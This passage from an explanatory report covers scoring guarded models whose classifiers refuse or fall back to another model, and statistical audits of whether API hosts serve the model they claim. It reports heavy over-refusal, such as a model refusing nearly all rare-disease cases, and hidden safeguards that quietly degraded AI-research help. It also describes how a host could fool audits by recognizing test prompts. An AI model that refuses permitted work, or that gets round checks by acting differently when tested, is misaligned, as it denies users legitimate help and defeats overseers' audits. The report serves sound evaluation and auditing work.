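Converting the percentages back into counts suggests an explanation. If there were 101 untouched tasks, passes on 23, 24 and 16 of them would give 22.8%, 23.8% and 15.8%, the three rates in the table. Nine passes on 51 switched tasks would give 17.6%. That makes 152 tasks, the number on the benchmark's official leaderboard according to *Tev* (2026), a paper on training agents. Fable 5 would then have passed 32 of 152 tasks, or 21.1%, and 34% of the tasks would have switched models, close to the article's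 35%.

The composites don't fit 152 tasks. The 22.0% composite, for example, falls between 33 passes (21.7%) and 34 passes (22.4%). They do fit 150 tasks, where 33 passes are exactly 22.0% and GPT-5.5's 36 passes are exactly 24.0%. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark, gives 150 as the number of public tasks. The article therefore probably computed its composites over a slightly different task list from its other figures. This is a reconstruction from percentages, and a reader who needs the exact composite would need the pass counts from the benchmark's team. Until then, about 21% is the figure that agrees with the separate rates.

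The error doesn't change the ranking, and the differences at the top are small. On the untouched tasks, GPT-5.5 passed one more task than Fable 5, which is no evidence that it is the better model.

### Why the untouched tasks are not a random sample

A score based only on the tasks the classifiers left untouched comes from Fable 5 alone. But the classifiers remove tasks by topic, so the remaining tasks are a different test from the full set.

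On MedQA, 92.3% of the questions that Fable 5 refused came from Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the questions it answered. On a set of specialist questions with images, 62.5% of the refused questions were in the "basic science" category, compared with 13.6% of the others. Clinical questions therefore made up a larger share of the remaining questions than of the full test in both cases.

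The refused questions can be harder or easier than the rest. On MedQA, most were ones that all three other models answered correctly, so leaving them out removed points that Fable 5 would probably have won. On other tests the classifiers might remove the hardest tasks, and the score on only the untouched questions would then overstate the model's ability.

Leaving out refused questions affects comparisons with other models. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that, on the questions it answered, Fable 5 matched or beat every other model on every benchmark. On MedQA, they compare its 96.6% on 1,051 questions with GPT-5's 96.0% on all 1,273. GPT-5 answered about 1,222 questions correctly, including between 179 and 222 that Fable 5 refused. It therefore scored between 95.1% and 99.2% on the 1,051 questions Fable 5 answered, so it could have done better or worse than Fable 5. Rescoring GPT-5's saved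 answers on those questions would show which model did better. The Agents' Last Exam testers used a better method, comparing all the models on the same untouched tasks, though the result holds only for those tasks.

Some guarded products refuse so many questions that few or no answers can be scored. On RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, and only six answers could be scored. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning* reports that the classifier on Claude Opus 5 refused all 27 questions in a pilot that asked the model to infer a rule from examples. Opus 5's strict score on that pilot would be zero, and it has no untouched-only score.

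Refusals also vary within a topic. Fable 5 answered two of RareBench's three Marfan syndrome cases and refused the third, though all three came from the same source. The refused items may differ somewhat if the test is repeated, so testers should publish a list of them along with the score.

### Tasks that two models share

In a test of single questions, one model answers each question, but an agent sends many requests during one task, and a classifier may flag only some of them. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in locked-down computer environments, ran Fable 5 with the fallback on. Fable 5 handled every request in 72.4% of the trials, Opus 4.8 handled every request in 12.9%, and both models worked on the same task in the remaining 14.7%. The agent software detected nothing unusual when the model changed. The study treats its results as the behavior of the whole guarded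 route and publishes the share of fallback with them, which is a good example for other studies.

With mixed tasks, q is the pass rate on all tasks that used the fallback, not Opus 4.8's accuracy on its own. A "strict" score can then mean two things. One tester may turn the fallback off, so that a refusal can end the task or force the agent to try something else. Another may leave it on and afterwards count every task that used it as failed, even if Opus 4.8 handled only one minor step. The two methods can give different scores on the same tasks.

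Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) uses the second method for the next version of the model. It publishes both scores and the number of tasks with fallback, so readers can also calculate the untouched-only score. SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.

| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback | Blended | Strict | Untouched only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
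| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

The three scores are within eight points of each other on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but on SRE Bench the highest is four times the lowest. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, while runs that fell back to another model passed only 32 of 195. The fallback models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, may have been weaker on these tasks, or the classifiers may have flagged the harder ones. We can't tell which from these scores, but running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks could show it.

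The share of refusals also depends on the harness. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 on the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark and got refusals on 49.3% of tasks in one harness and 16.8% in another. With Claude Opus 5, the first harness generally produced fewer refusals than the second. Two testers can therefore use the same model, tasks and classifiers but get different values of a, so correcting one tester's strict score with the other's refusal rate would give the wrong result.

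A tester who reaches the model through another company's product may not know whether the fallback ran. Endor Labs (2026), a software security company, tested Fable 5 inside the coding tool Cursor on security tasks. It saw no switch to Opus 4.8 but said that it hadn't checked well enough to rule one out, so the fallback entry has to stay unknown when comparing this report with another. Cursor also served a mixture of variants with and without reasoning during the run. The blog post says the test ended on 12 January 2026, five months before Anthropic released the model, so the correct date is presumably 12 June.

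### Interventions that users could not see

The calculations so far assume that a tester can find out which tasks the safeguards affected. For requests about developing frontier AI, this wasn't true at launch. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would make Fable 5's help less effective, without being visible to users or falling back to another model. The possible methods were changing the user's prompt, adding a "steering vector" that shifts the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, and making small adjustments to the weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

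Anthropic said it hid the safeguards because users can probe a visible one to learn what triggers it. A visible safeguard therefore has to apply to more requests, while a hidden one can be narrow and produce few false positives. After strong criticism, the company reversed the decision within 48 hours, called it the wrong tradeoff and apologized. Flagged requests of this kind would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, or return a reason for the refusal on the API. Anthropic warned that the visible version would produce more false positives. It updated the system card on 11 June, so only copies of the first edition contain the original passage.

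For most tests, the hidden interventions probably made no difference. At 0.03% of traffic, a benchmark of 1,000 ordinary requests would include 0.3 affected ones on average. But that figure is a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with training AI models. In a benchmark on building the software that trains large models, the share could have been far higher, and nobody outside Anthropic could have measured it. Such a test would have scored a model that had been deliberately made less effective, with nothing in the responses to indicate it.

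Anthropic said the reversal would begin that week, so the hidden version may have stayed in use for some time after the announcement. Testers should therefore not compare Fable 5's results on AI research tasks from the first days after launch with later results unless Anthropic can confirm which safeguards were active. The change increased the number of flagged requests, but it made testing easier because testers can now count the affected tasks and calculate all three scores.

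### The 30-day storage rule

ARC Prize, a prominent tester, published no verified score at launch. It keeps some of its puzzles private so that developers can't train on them. Anthropic requires all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar capability to be stored for 30 days, even when the request comes through another company. Anthropic says it needs the data to detect complex attacks and reduce false alarms, won't train models on it, and logs every time an employee looks at it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to expose its private test set on these terms and said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. Some other testers also held back their private prompts.

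Anthropic's promises reduce the risk but don't remove it, because ARC Prize can't check what happens to the stored questions and couldn't make them secret again after a leak. The value of a private test depends on that secrecy. Sun and colleagues have published only 150 of their 1,490 tasks for the same reason.

The storage rule also affects which scores get published, because it is easy to accept for testers whose questions are public and hardest for those whose tests are best protected. Published results for such a model may therefore come disproportionately from tests whose questions were already online and which the model may have seen during training. A missing ARC Prize score isn't evidence of how well Fable 5 solves puzzles, and readers shouldn't count it as a failure or a refusal.

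### Can outsiders measure the model at all?

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards make it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. A score with the safeguards off would describe a version the public can't use, and a score with them on could become outdated because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. The problem looks much smaller in Anthropic's early data, where more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback. Anthropic says the model's performance in those sessions is effectively the same as that of Mythos 5.

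These positions are less far apart than they seem, because the 95% counts the sessions of ordinary users and the testers counted benchmark tasks.

| Test or source | What was counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | User sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis' index | Tasks | About 8% |
| MedQA | Questions | 17.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks | About 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | Questions | 37.6–44.4%, from the calculation above |
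| RareBench | Cases | 99.4% |

Benchmarks contain far more science and security questions than everyday use does, so all these figures can be correct. Even Anthropic's own tests led to switches more often than its users' sessions did. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarizes the system card, 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials triggered a safety refusal and switched to Opus 4.8. The 95% figure is more relevant to a company that uses Fable 5 to write reports, but it would be badly misleading for a hospital's research group.

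Testers can measure Fable 5 directly on topics that the classifiers don't block, so "impossible" is too strong for those topics. They have to take Anthropic's word only for the claim that Fable 5 equals Mythos 5. The objection holds for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where an outsider with an ordinary account can measure what the product does but not what the underlying model could do without the safeguards.

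Good evidence supports the argument about a moving target. Anthropic suspended access to both models shortly after launch and restored Fable 5 on the public API on 1 July with a new cyber classifier. Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, tested Fable 5 before and after this change. On APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported a score of 65.5% in June, with a statistical error of plus or minus 6.2 points. After the new release, Mercor measured 54.8%. Almost all of the loss came from tasks that ask the model to find faults using a running system's logs and measurements, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score on tasks that involve connecting software systems fell by only two points. On Mercor's benchmark of office and legal work, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

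Mercor attributes the loss to the added safeguards. This fits the pattern, since reading a system's logs to find a fault resembles some security work, but a count of flagged tasks in both runs would be stronger evidence. Because the two tests listed the same model name and were only weeks apart, a reader who didn't know about the new classifier might have concluded that Anthropic had made the model worse at programming.

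A dated score is a valid measurement of the product on that date. For a guarded model, the date and the classifier version matter as much as the model snapshot, but providers rarely publish classifier version numbers.

### Which score answers which question

| Question | Score to use |
|---|---|
| What will someone get from the app, or from the API with fallback on? | Blended, with the share of fallback and the name of the second model |
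| What will a developer get from the API with default settings? | Strict, from a run without fallback |
| How good is the guarded model where its classifiers don't intervene? | Untouched only, with every other model scored on the same tasks |
| How often does the product refuse or switch, and on what? | The share of affected tasks, by topic |
| What could the weights do on the flagged topics? | None of the three; this needs Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted or a helpful-only model |

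When two reports use different scores, a reader can sometimes convert one score into the other. The most useful extra figure is the number of affected tasks, which lets a reader calculate limits on the strict score, as with Humanity's Last Exam. If the testers also report how many of those tasks succeeded, the reader can calculate all three scores exactly. Most testers can recover both numbers from their saved API responses or session logs, and a reader with two conflicting reports on a guarded model should ask for these numbers before looking for another explanation.

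## Testing from samples whether two endpoints serve the same model

Log probability tracking and B3IT monitor one endpoint over time with very short prompts. Two testers may instead need to compare answers of ordinary length from two endpoints, or from one endpoint on two dates, and decide whether the same system could have produced both sets. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem.

The tester chooses a set of prompts and sends each one several times to both endpoints with the same settings. Each prompt has many possible answers with different probabilities. The null hypothesis is that both endpoints give each answer with the same probability:

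P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the set and every answer y

P stands for the first endpoint's probabilities and Q for the second's. From the two samples, the tester computes a number that tends to grow as the endpoints differ more, and rejects the null hypothesis that P = Q if the number is larger than chance would normally produce. The tester sets the false-alarm rate in advance, usually at 5% or 1%. The test's power depends on how many answers the tester collects and on how the endpoints differ, which the tester doesn't know. Researchers therefore estimate power by changing a model in known ways and counting how often the test detects the change.

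If the answers are single words, the tester can compare how often each endpoint gives each word. This stops working for longer answers. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so even a two-token answer has more than 16 billion possibilities. A few hundred 50-token answers will rarely include the same one twice, even if they all come from one model.

### Model Equality Testing

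Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare how similar the answers are instead of counting exact matches. They use a similarity score (a "kernel") related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ. Their score k(y, y′) counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The distance between the endpoints is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

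MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

E stands for an average over pairs of answers. The first term is the average similarity of two answers from the first endpoint, the second is the same average for the second endpoint, and the third is the average similarity of one answer from each. If both endpoints have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Suppose a tester asks for three words about the weather and gets three answers from each endpoint.

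| Reference endpoint | New endpoint |
|---|---|
| warm and dry | cold but dry |
| warm and wet | mild but wet |
| cold and dry | cold but wet |

The three pairs within the reference sample match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.67. The pairs within the new sample match in 1, 2 and 2 positions, also an average of 1.67. The nine pairs with one answer from each sample match in six positions in total, an average of 0.67. The estimated MMD is 1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.67 = 2.0.

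A permutation test, which log probability tracking also uses, shows whether 2.0 is unusually large. The six answers can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and the tester recalculates the MMD for each. The real split gives 2.0, and the others give 1.44, 0.89, −0.22 (twice) and −0.78 (five times). Only one of the ten values is as large as 2.0, so the p-value is 0.10. With three answers per endpoint, no result could reach the 5% level, however different the answers were. With four per endpoint, there are 35 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. Real tests have too many splits to try them all, so the tester uses a random selection.

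Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on five open-weight models. They collected ten continuations of up to 50 tokens from each side for each of 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power across the alterations they tried was 77.4%, but results varied widely between individual models. The table shows the test's rejection rates, including those for Gemma 2, which they tested separately from the main five.

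| Model | Hidden watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test rejected the 8-bit version of Gemma 2 no more often than it rejected an unchanged model, so a pass would give no information about whether a host was serving the 8-bit version. The similarity score does greatly improve detection when there is a difference to detect. A version of the test that counted only identical answers detected the 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B 5% of the time.

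APIs usually return text rather than tokens, so an outside tester has to compare characters, which lowers the test's power. Power fell from 93% to 38% for the 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, but collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of ten raised it to almost 100%. The test always detected a swap to a model from another family, but it missed some swaps between Llama models.

The score also has two weaknesses because it compares answers position by position. First, it misses differences in how words combine. If one endpoint gives "yes yes" or "no no", each half the time, and the other gives "yes no" or "no yes", each half the time, they never produce the same answer. But at each position both have "yes" half the time, so the MMD is exactly zero. Second, the score is sensitive to shifts. If one endpoint puts an extra space at the start of every answer, every later character moves by one place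 and otherwise identical answers hardly match.

Many benchmark runs save only one answer per prompt, which isn't enough for this test. The first two averages need at least two answers to the same prompt from the same endpoint.

### 31 Llama endpoints in summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested commercial hosts, collecting answers in July and August 2024 from 31 endpoints at nine companies, covering four versions of Llama. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. They used both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy because hosts commonly use either, and counted a test as a rejection only if the endpoint differed from both copies at the 1% level. They repeated the test ten times for each endpoint, which failed if at least half of the tests were rejections.

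Eleven endpoints failed, including all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Amazon had three or four failures. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the eleventh failure was Amazon's or Replicate's copy of Llama 3 70B. Both copies were borderline, failing between 32% and 58% of repeated tests, so the total is more reliable than the list of which endpoints failed. At the time, only Fireworks and Together AI disclosed any changes that could affect the answers. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this connection and said they shared nothing with any host before publication.

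An endpoint can fail the test with a large loss of quality or with none. On a set of 20 programming problems, the 32-bit reference copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave correct answers 67% of the time. Perplexity's endpoint was correct 6% of the time and Fireworks' endpoint 68%, even though every repeated test on those problems flagged the Fireworks endpoint. These accuracy figures are rough, since the researchers' own 16-bit copy scored only 39%. Across all pairs of endpoints, the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap, and it couldn't show which endpoint was better.

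The results are more than two years old, too old to judge these hosts by today. The audit also shows how easily a reference copy can go wrong. The standard chat template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date into the prompt. The hosts' reported token counts didn't match that template, so the researchers used an older one without the date. By October 2024 Together AI had switched to the template with the date. A tester who reused the summer's reference copy in October would have given it a different prompt from the one Together AI gave its model, even if the weights were the same.

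### Providers that recognize a test

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt about ten times, so a dishonest host could look for repeated prompts, answer them with the advertised model and give everyone else a cheaper one. The host could also use the cheaper model for only a fraction of requests, which would make the substitution harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is harder for a host to recognize because it sends each prompt to the endpoint only once.

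1. Take 100 questions that real users have asked a chatbot, and send each one to the endpoint once.
2. Run the published weights locally and collect 100 answers to each question.
3. Score every answer with the local model. At each position, the model ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer, so an answer full of unlikely words gets a high score.
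4. For each question, find the share r of local answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the 100 values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

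Here n is the number of questions and rᵢ is the i-th smallest value. With four questions, perfectly even values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Values of 0.10, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.85 give an ω² of 0.02. Values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the 5% cutoff of roughly 0.45. In the second case the endpoint's answers are unusually unlikely under the local model, which suggests that something other than that model produced them.

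Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that replaced anywhere from none to all of the answers, and averaged each test's power over these rates. With the same number of API requests, their rank test had an average power of 0.39 against a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.21 for the MMD test. The two tests were nearly equal against a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B (0.64 and 0.63), and neither could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. Hidden system prompts that weaken a model's refusals were much easier to detect, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test.

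The rank test also gave fewer false alarms on a real endpoint. The MMD test rejected a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every run, while the rank test rejected it in 19% of runs. The host was dropping the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

Sending each question once makes a test harder to spot, but a host that knows the method could still evade it by using the genuine model for exactly those questions where the cheaper one would give unusual ranks. Zhu and colleagues did not test this. Their method also needs the weights, so it can't be used on a closed model.

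### Honest hosts with other settings

Both tests compare the endpoint with one setup of the model. An honest host may use the advertised weights with a different temperature, default system prompt or penalty on repeated words, which changes the distribution of its answers. Gao and colleagues found that their test almost always detected a change of temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 on identical weights. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added system prompts to five open-weight models without changing the weights. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the MMD test rejected in 67% of cases and the rank test in 53%. A tester who treated these rejections as proof of a swapped model would have wrongly accused the host in more than half of these cases.

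Whether this counts as an error depends on what the tester wants to know. If two groups want to compare refusal rates, a system prompt that only one of them had matters as much as different weights would, so the test should reject. If a customer suspects a host of substituting a cheaper model, the same rejection is a false alarm.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the customer's question by widening the null hypothesis from one reference setup to a pool of 16 to 19 legitimate ones, which differ in temperature, limits on unlikely words, repetition penalty, system prompt and numerical precision. The null hypothesis is that at least one of them produced the answers. The test uses how probable each answer is under the claimed model. A new setting usually makes the whole batch somewhat more or less probable, while a host that swaps models on some requests produces a few answers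 that remain very improbable.

For each answer, the auditor runs the published weights and calculates

z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability at temperature T), Hₜ is the surprisal the model would expect at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. Suppose an answer has 25 tokens, each with an expected surprisal of 1 and a variance of 1. The expected total is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. An answer with a total of 30 has z = 1, which is ordinary, and one with a total of 42 has z = 3.4.

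The auditor then finds the temperature at which the z-scores of the whole batch add up to almost zero, which removes most of the shift caused by the host's settings, and counts the answers that still have z above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a batch of 200 honest answers would contain about 0.3 such answers on average, but real settings produce more. To set a limit, the auditor simulates honest batches for every setup in the pool, finds the 95th percentile of the count for each setup, and takes the highest. The auditor flags a batch if its count exceeds this limit, which was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200 in the experiments.

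The team, from TokenRhythm Technologies, tried this on 26 endpoints it considered honest (17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B-it). It used short answers of at most 30 tokens and longer ones with the host's default settings. To estimate power, it mixed real answers from a substitute model into answers from its own copy of the claimed model. The table shows results for 200 requests.

| Claimed model and answer length | Substitute | Highest false-alarm rate | Power at 5% substitution | At 10% | At 25% |
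|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B from a third-party host | 3.5% | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B from a third-party host | 0.2% | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.3% | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 6.9% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

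The highest false-alarm rate at any of the 26 endpoints was 6.9%. With a tenth of the answers replaced, the test had at least 69% power in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. The second and third rows involve the same older model, but the test detected it in only one of them, so power depends on how the host runs the substitute as well as on which model it is.

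The false-alarm rates depend on which legitimate settings the pool includes. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition penalties from the pool, the test flagged the developer's own Qwen endpoint in 26.9% of audits, because that endpoint applies such a penalty by default. Another host could use a legitimate setting that nobody thought to include. The test flagged a host that adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, though the team had already excluded that host from the 26. The team assumed those 26 were honest, based on the hosts' own descriptions and a short check of whether they obeyed the temperature setting.

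A wider null hypothesis also reduces power. Under the same pool of setups, the company's adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests detected none of the 10% substitutions. The MMD version used two answers per prompt instead of ten, but a separate check with ten also detected no substitutions at rates up to 25%. The original researchers might have adapted their tests better. Some loss of power is unavoidable, though, because a test can't reject an endpoint for resembling a setup the tester has agreed to accept. The pool includes 4-bit weights, so a pass would not show that two testers' hosts used the same precision.

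### Tool choices, knowledge questions and a general doubt

Wang and colleagues' test, AgentProv, avoids much of the trouble with system prompts by comparing which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes. It gives the model a simple request and several tools that could all do the job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email. Models have stable preferences among such tools. The tester runs 20 of these situations 50 times each and uses a permutation test to compare how often the model chooses each tool at the two endpoints.

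On 36 open-weight models, AgentProv rejected all 630 pairs of different models and none of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself. The MMD and rank tests also rejected every different pair. AgentProv's advantage was that it rejected 7% of the time when system prompts were added, compared with the 67% and 53% above. The system-prompt result comes from only five models, and the open-weight models in the study had at most 14 billion parameters. AgentProv also distinguished all nine closed OpenAI models tested through OpenAI's API. Its robustness to system prompts is a drawback for a safety comparison, because a host could add a system prompt that changes how often the model refuses, and the tool choices would probably stay the same.

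KBF, a test by Yijia Fang and colleagues (2026), uses questions at the boundary of a model's knowledge. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, explain that KBF needs only ordinary access to the endpoints and also covers hosts that swap models on a fixed share of requests. They object that it combines its results with a task-specific rule, which gives no unified statistical interpretation when some questions reveal a much larger difference than others.

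Will Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), doubt that comparing outputs can settle the harder cases. They studied hosts that substitute a lower-precision copy, a smaller model or an earlier version, and hosts that make the swap only at random or avoid it on known benchmarks. Miao and colleagues report that Cai's group found simple comparisons can fail because the model, the requested settings and the host's software all affect the answers, which also vary for harmless reasons. The argument is strongest for small changes. If a quantized copy produces answers that some honest setup would also produce, no test can detect the copy more often than it falsely flags that setup, however many samples it uses.

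The experiments above support the doubt for 8-bit copies and for a recent version of the same model, where the tests' power was often close to their false-alarm rate. Larger swaps are easier to catch, and all the tests easily detect a different family of models if the host uses it for every request. Such swaps do happen. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of unofficial resellers in which 45.8% of the 24 endpoints checked failed an identity test, including one that claimed to offer GPT-5 but served the much smaller GLM-4-9B. To rule out the small changes, a tester needs evidence from the host, such as attestation.

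### Storing a reference sample for a closed model

Testers of a closed model can't run a local copy, so they have to use the first tester's stored answers as the reference. Miao and colleagues' method suits this well because it costs little and one set of stored answers can be reused in many later tests. It uses five prompts, three in English and two in Chinese, that ask the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and different models favor different options.

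1. On the day of the main test, the first tester sends each of the five prompts 1,000 times through the same endpoint and account. Miao and colleagues estimate that this costs between $0.06 and $0.96 for the four models they priced.
2. The first tester saves the raw answers, the exact text of the requests, the times, and every setting (temperature, top-p, reasoning effort, output limit and system prompt). Malformed answers and refusals stay in the data as a category of their own.
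3. Some days later, the first tester repeats a small part of this. If the test rejects often although nothing is known to have changed, the endpoint varies too much for the planned cutoff.
4. The second tester sends the same requests with the same settings, 50 per prompt, close to the date of the second main test. This costs at most five cents.
5. The second tester compares the counts prompt by prompt and combines the results, using a cutoff that the two testers agreed on beforehand.

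Suppose one prompt asks for A, B or C. The stored sample has 520, 300 and 180 of these answers, and the new sample has 15, 20 and 15. If nothing had changed, we would expect new counts of about 25.5, 15.2 and 9.3. Pearson's chi-squared statistic divides the squared gap between each observed and expected count by the expected count, then adds up the results over both samples. Here it is 9.8, giving a p-value of 0.0075.

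Testing five prompts makes a false alarm more likely, so the tester can't reject based on one prompt alone. Miao and colleagues combine the p-values with the formula T = (1/5) Σ tan(π(0.5 − pⱼ)), which gives very small p-values a large weight, and convert T into a single p-value of 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. If the other four prompts have p-values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, T is 8.6 and the combined p-value is 0.037. This is still significant at the 5% level, although only one prompt showed a clear difference.

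Miao and colleagues tried the method on 16 models, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models released in 2026. For the four claimed models they studied at different sample sizes, 50 answers per prompt led to the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. The substitute in these experiments answered every request, so the figure doesn't apply to partial substitution. The figure also comes from comparing different models, which are easier to tell apart than one model before and after a small update. They switched the models' reasoning off where they could and otherwise used the lowest effort. Testers who use the same settings for this check, but ran their main test at high effort, could miss a change that affects only long reasoning.

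For a safety test, the reference sample should include more than the five prompts, because a request to choose a color will never trigger a safeguard classifier. The first tester can add perhaps 20 prompts from the main test, including some that the model refused, and send each at least ten times. The testers can compare those answers with the MMD test, or grade them and compare the refusal rates. Comparing refusal rates is less sensitive to changes in wording and closer to what the two reports disagree about.

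### What a rejection or a pass supports

A rejection is evidence that the two sets of answers came from different distributions, but it doesn't identify the cause. Miao and colleagues say that their test can't distinguish a swapped model from an added search tool, a hidden prompt or another change in the host's software, and found that small changes to the settings can cause rejection for some models. With a stored reference sample, a rejection also can't show whether the change was temporary or lasting, or whether it happened before or after the first tester's other measurements that day. The next step is to check the settings in both records and repeat the comparison. If the test rejects again, the testers can change one setting at a time to see whether the difference disappears.

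The size of the difference matters too, because with enough samples a test will detect changes that nobody would notice. Gao and colleagues also measured MMD between pairs of known models and found that Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was (0.03 in both cases). Two testers can make a similar comparison by sampling a neighboring version and checking whether the gap between their own samples is larger or smaller than the gap to that version.

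A pass can be weak evidence that two endpoints serve the same model, depending on the test's power. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a host answers a tenth of its Qwen3.8 requests with the older Qwen3.6. For short answers, API-TAIL has a power of 33% against this substitution and a false-alarm rate of at most 3.5%. After a pass, the chance of substitution is still about 15%, whereas a power of 99% would lower it to about 0.3%. After a rejection, the chance is about 70%, so a second test is needed before accusing anyone. A report of no difference should therefore give the number of prompts and answers and the power against at least one plausible change.

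Even when a test with high power detects no difference, the result applies only to the prompts, settings, account and dates tested. A host can treat other customers or topics differently, and a provider that recognizes the test prompts can answer them with the genuine model.

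## Obtaining proof from the developer or host

Testers who only compare answers often fail to detect an 8-bit copy of a model, and a host that recognizes their test prompts can deceive them. The company that ran the model can offer better evidence by confirming the snapshot in writing, publishing a hash of the weights, running the model in protected hardware that signs a report, or supplying a mathematical proof of the computation. The table lists these options from weakest to strongest.

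| Evidence | What it fixes | What the tester checks | What it often leaves out | Whom the tester must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confirmation | Nothing technical | Whether the names and dates match the test | Anything the tester didn't ask about | The developer and its internal records | An email |
| Content hash | The exact contents of the hashed files | Whether two hashes match | System prompt, classifiers, routing | The host, to run the files it hashed | Minutes of computing |
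| Attested run | The weights and software on one protected server | Signatures and the server's record of what it loaded | The router and any classifier on another machine | The chip makers and whoever set up the server | Special hardware and much engineering |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights and the calculation behind one answer | The proof itself | Everything outside the proven calculation | The mathematics and the code that defines the calculation | Very high for large models |

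### Written confirmation

A confirmation is most useful if it names the snapshot, the endpoint, the dates and the active safeguards. Testers already have weaker confirmations. One is the model name that the provider returns with each API answer. Another is the statement in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot.

An honest confirmation can still be wrong, for example if it comes from an employee who uses an internal build, as many at Anthropic did with Claude Code in spring 2026. Testers can reduce this risk by sending the developer the times and request IDs of a few calls, so that its staff can look them up in their logs.

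### Hashes, and Replicate's versions

With an open-weight model, a tester can download the files, compute their hash and compare it with the one the developer published. With a closed model, the developer can publish a hash without revealing the weights. Only someone with access to the files, such as an auditor, can recompute it, but the developer can't later pass off different weights as the ones it hashed. If a system card and an API response contained the same hash, readers could match the response to the card.

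A provider could cover more than the weights by hashing the system prompt, the classifiers and the settings as well, and then hashing the results together:

H = hash(h(weights) ‖ h(prompt) ‖ h(classifiers) ‖ h(settings))

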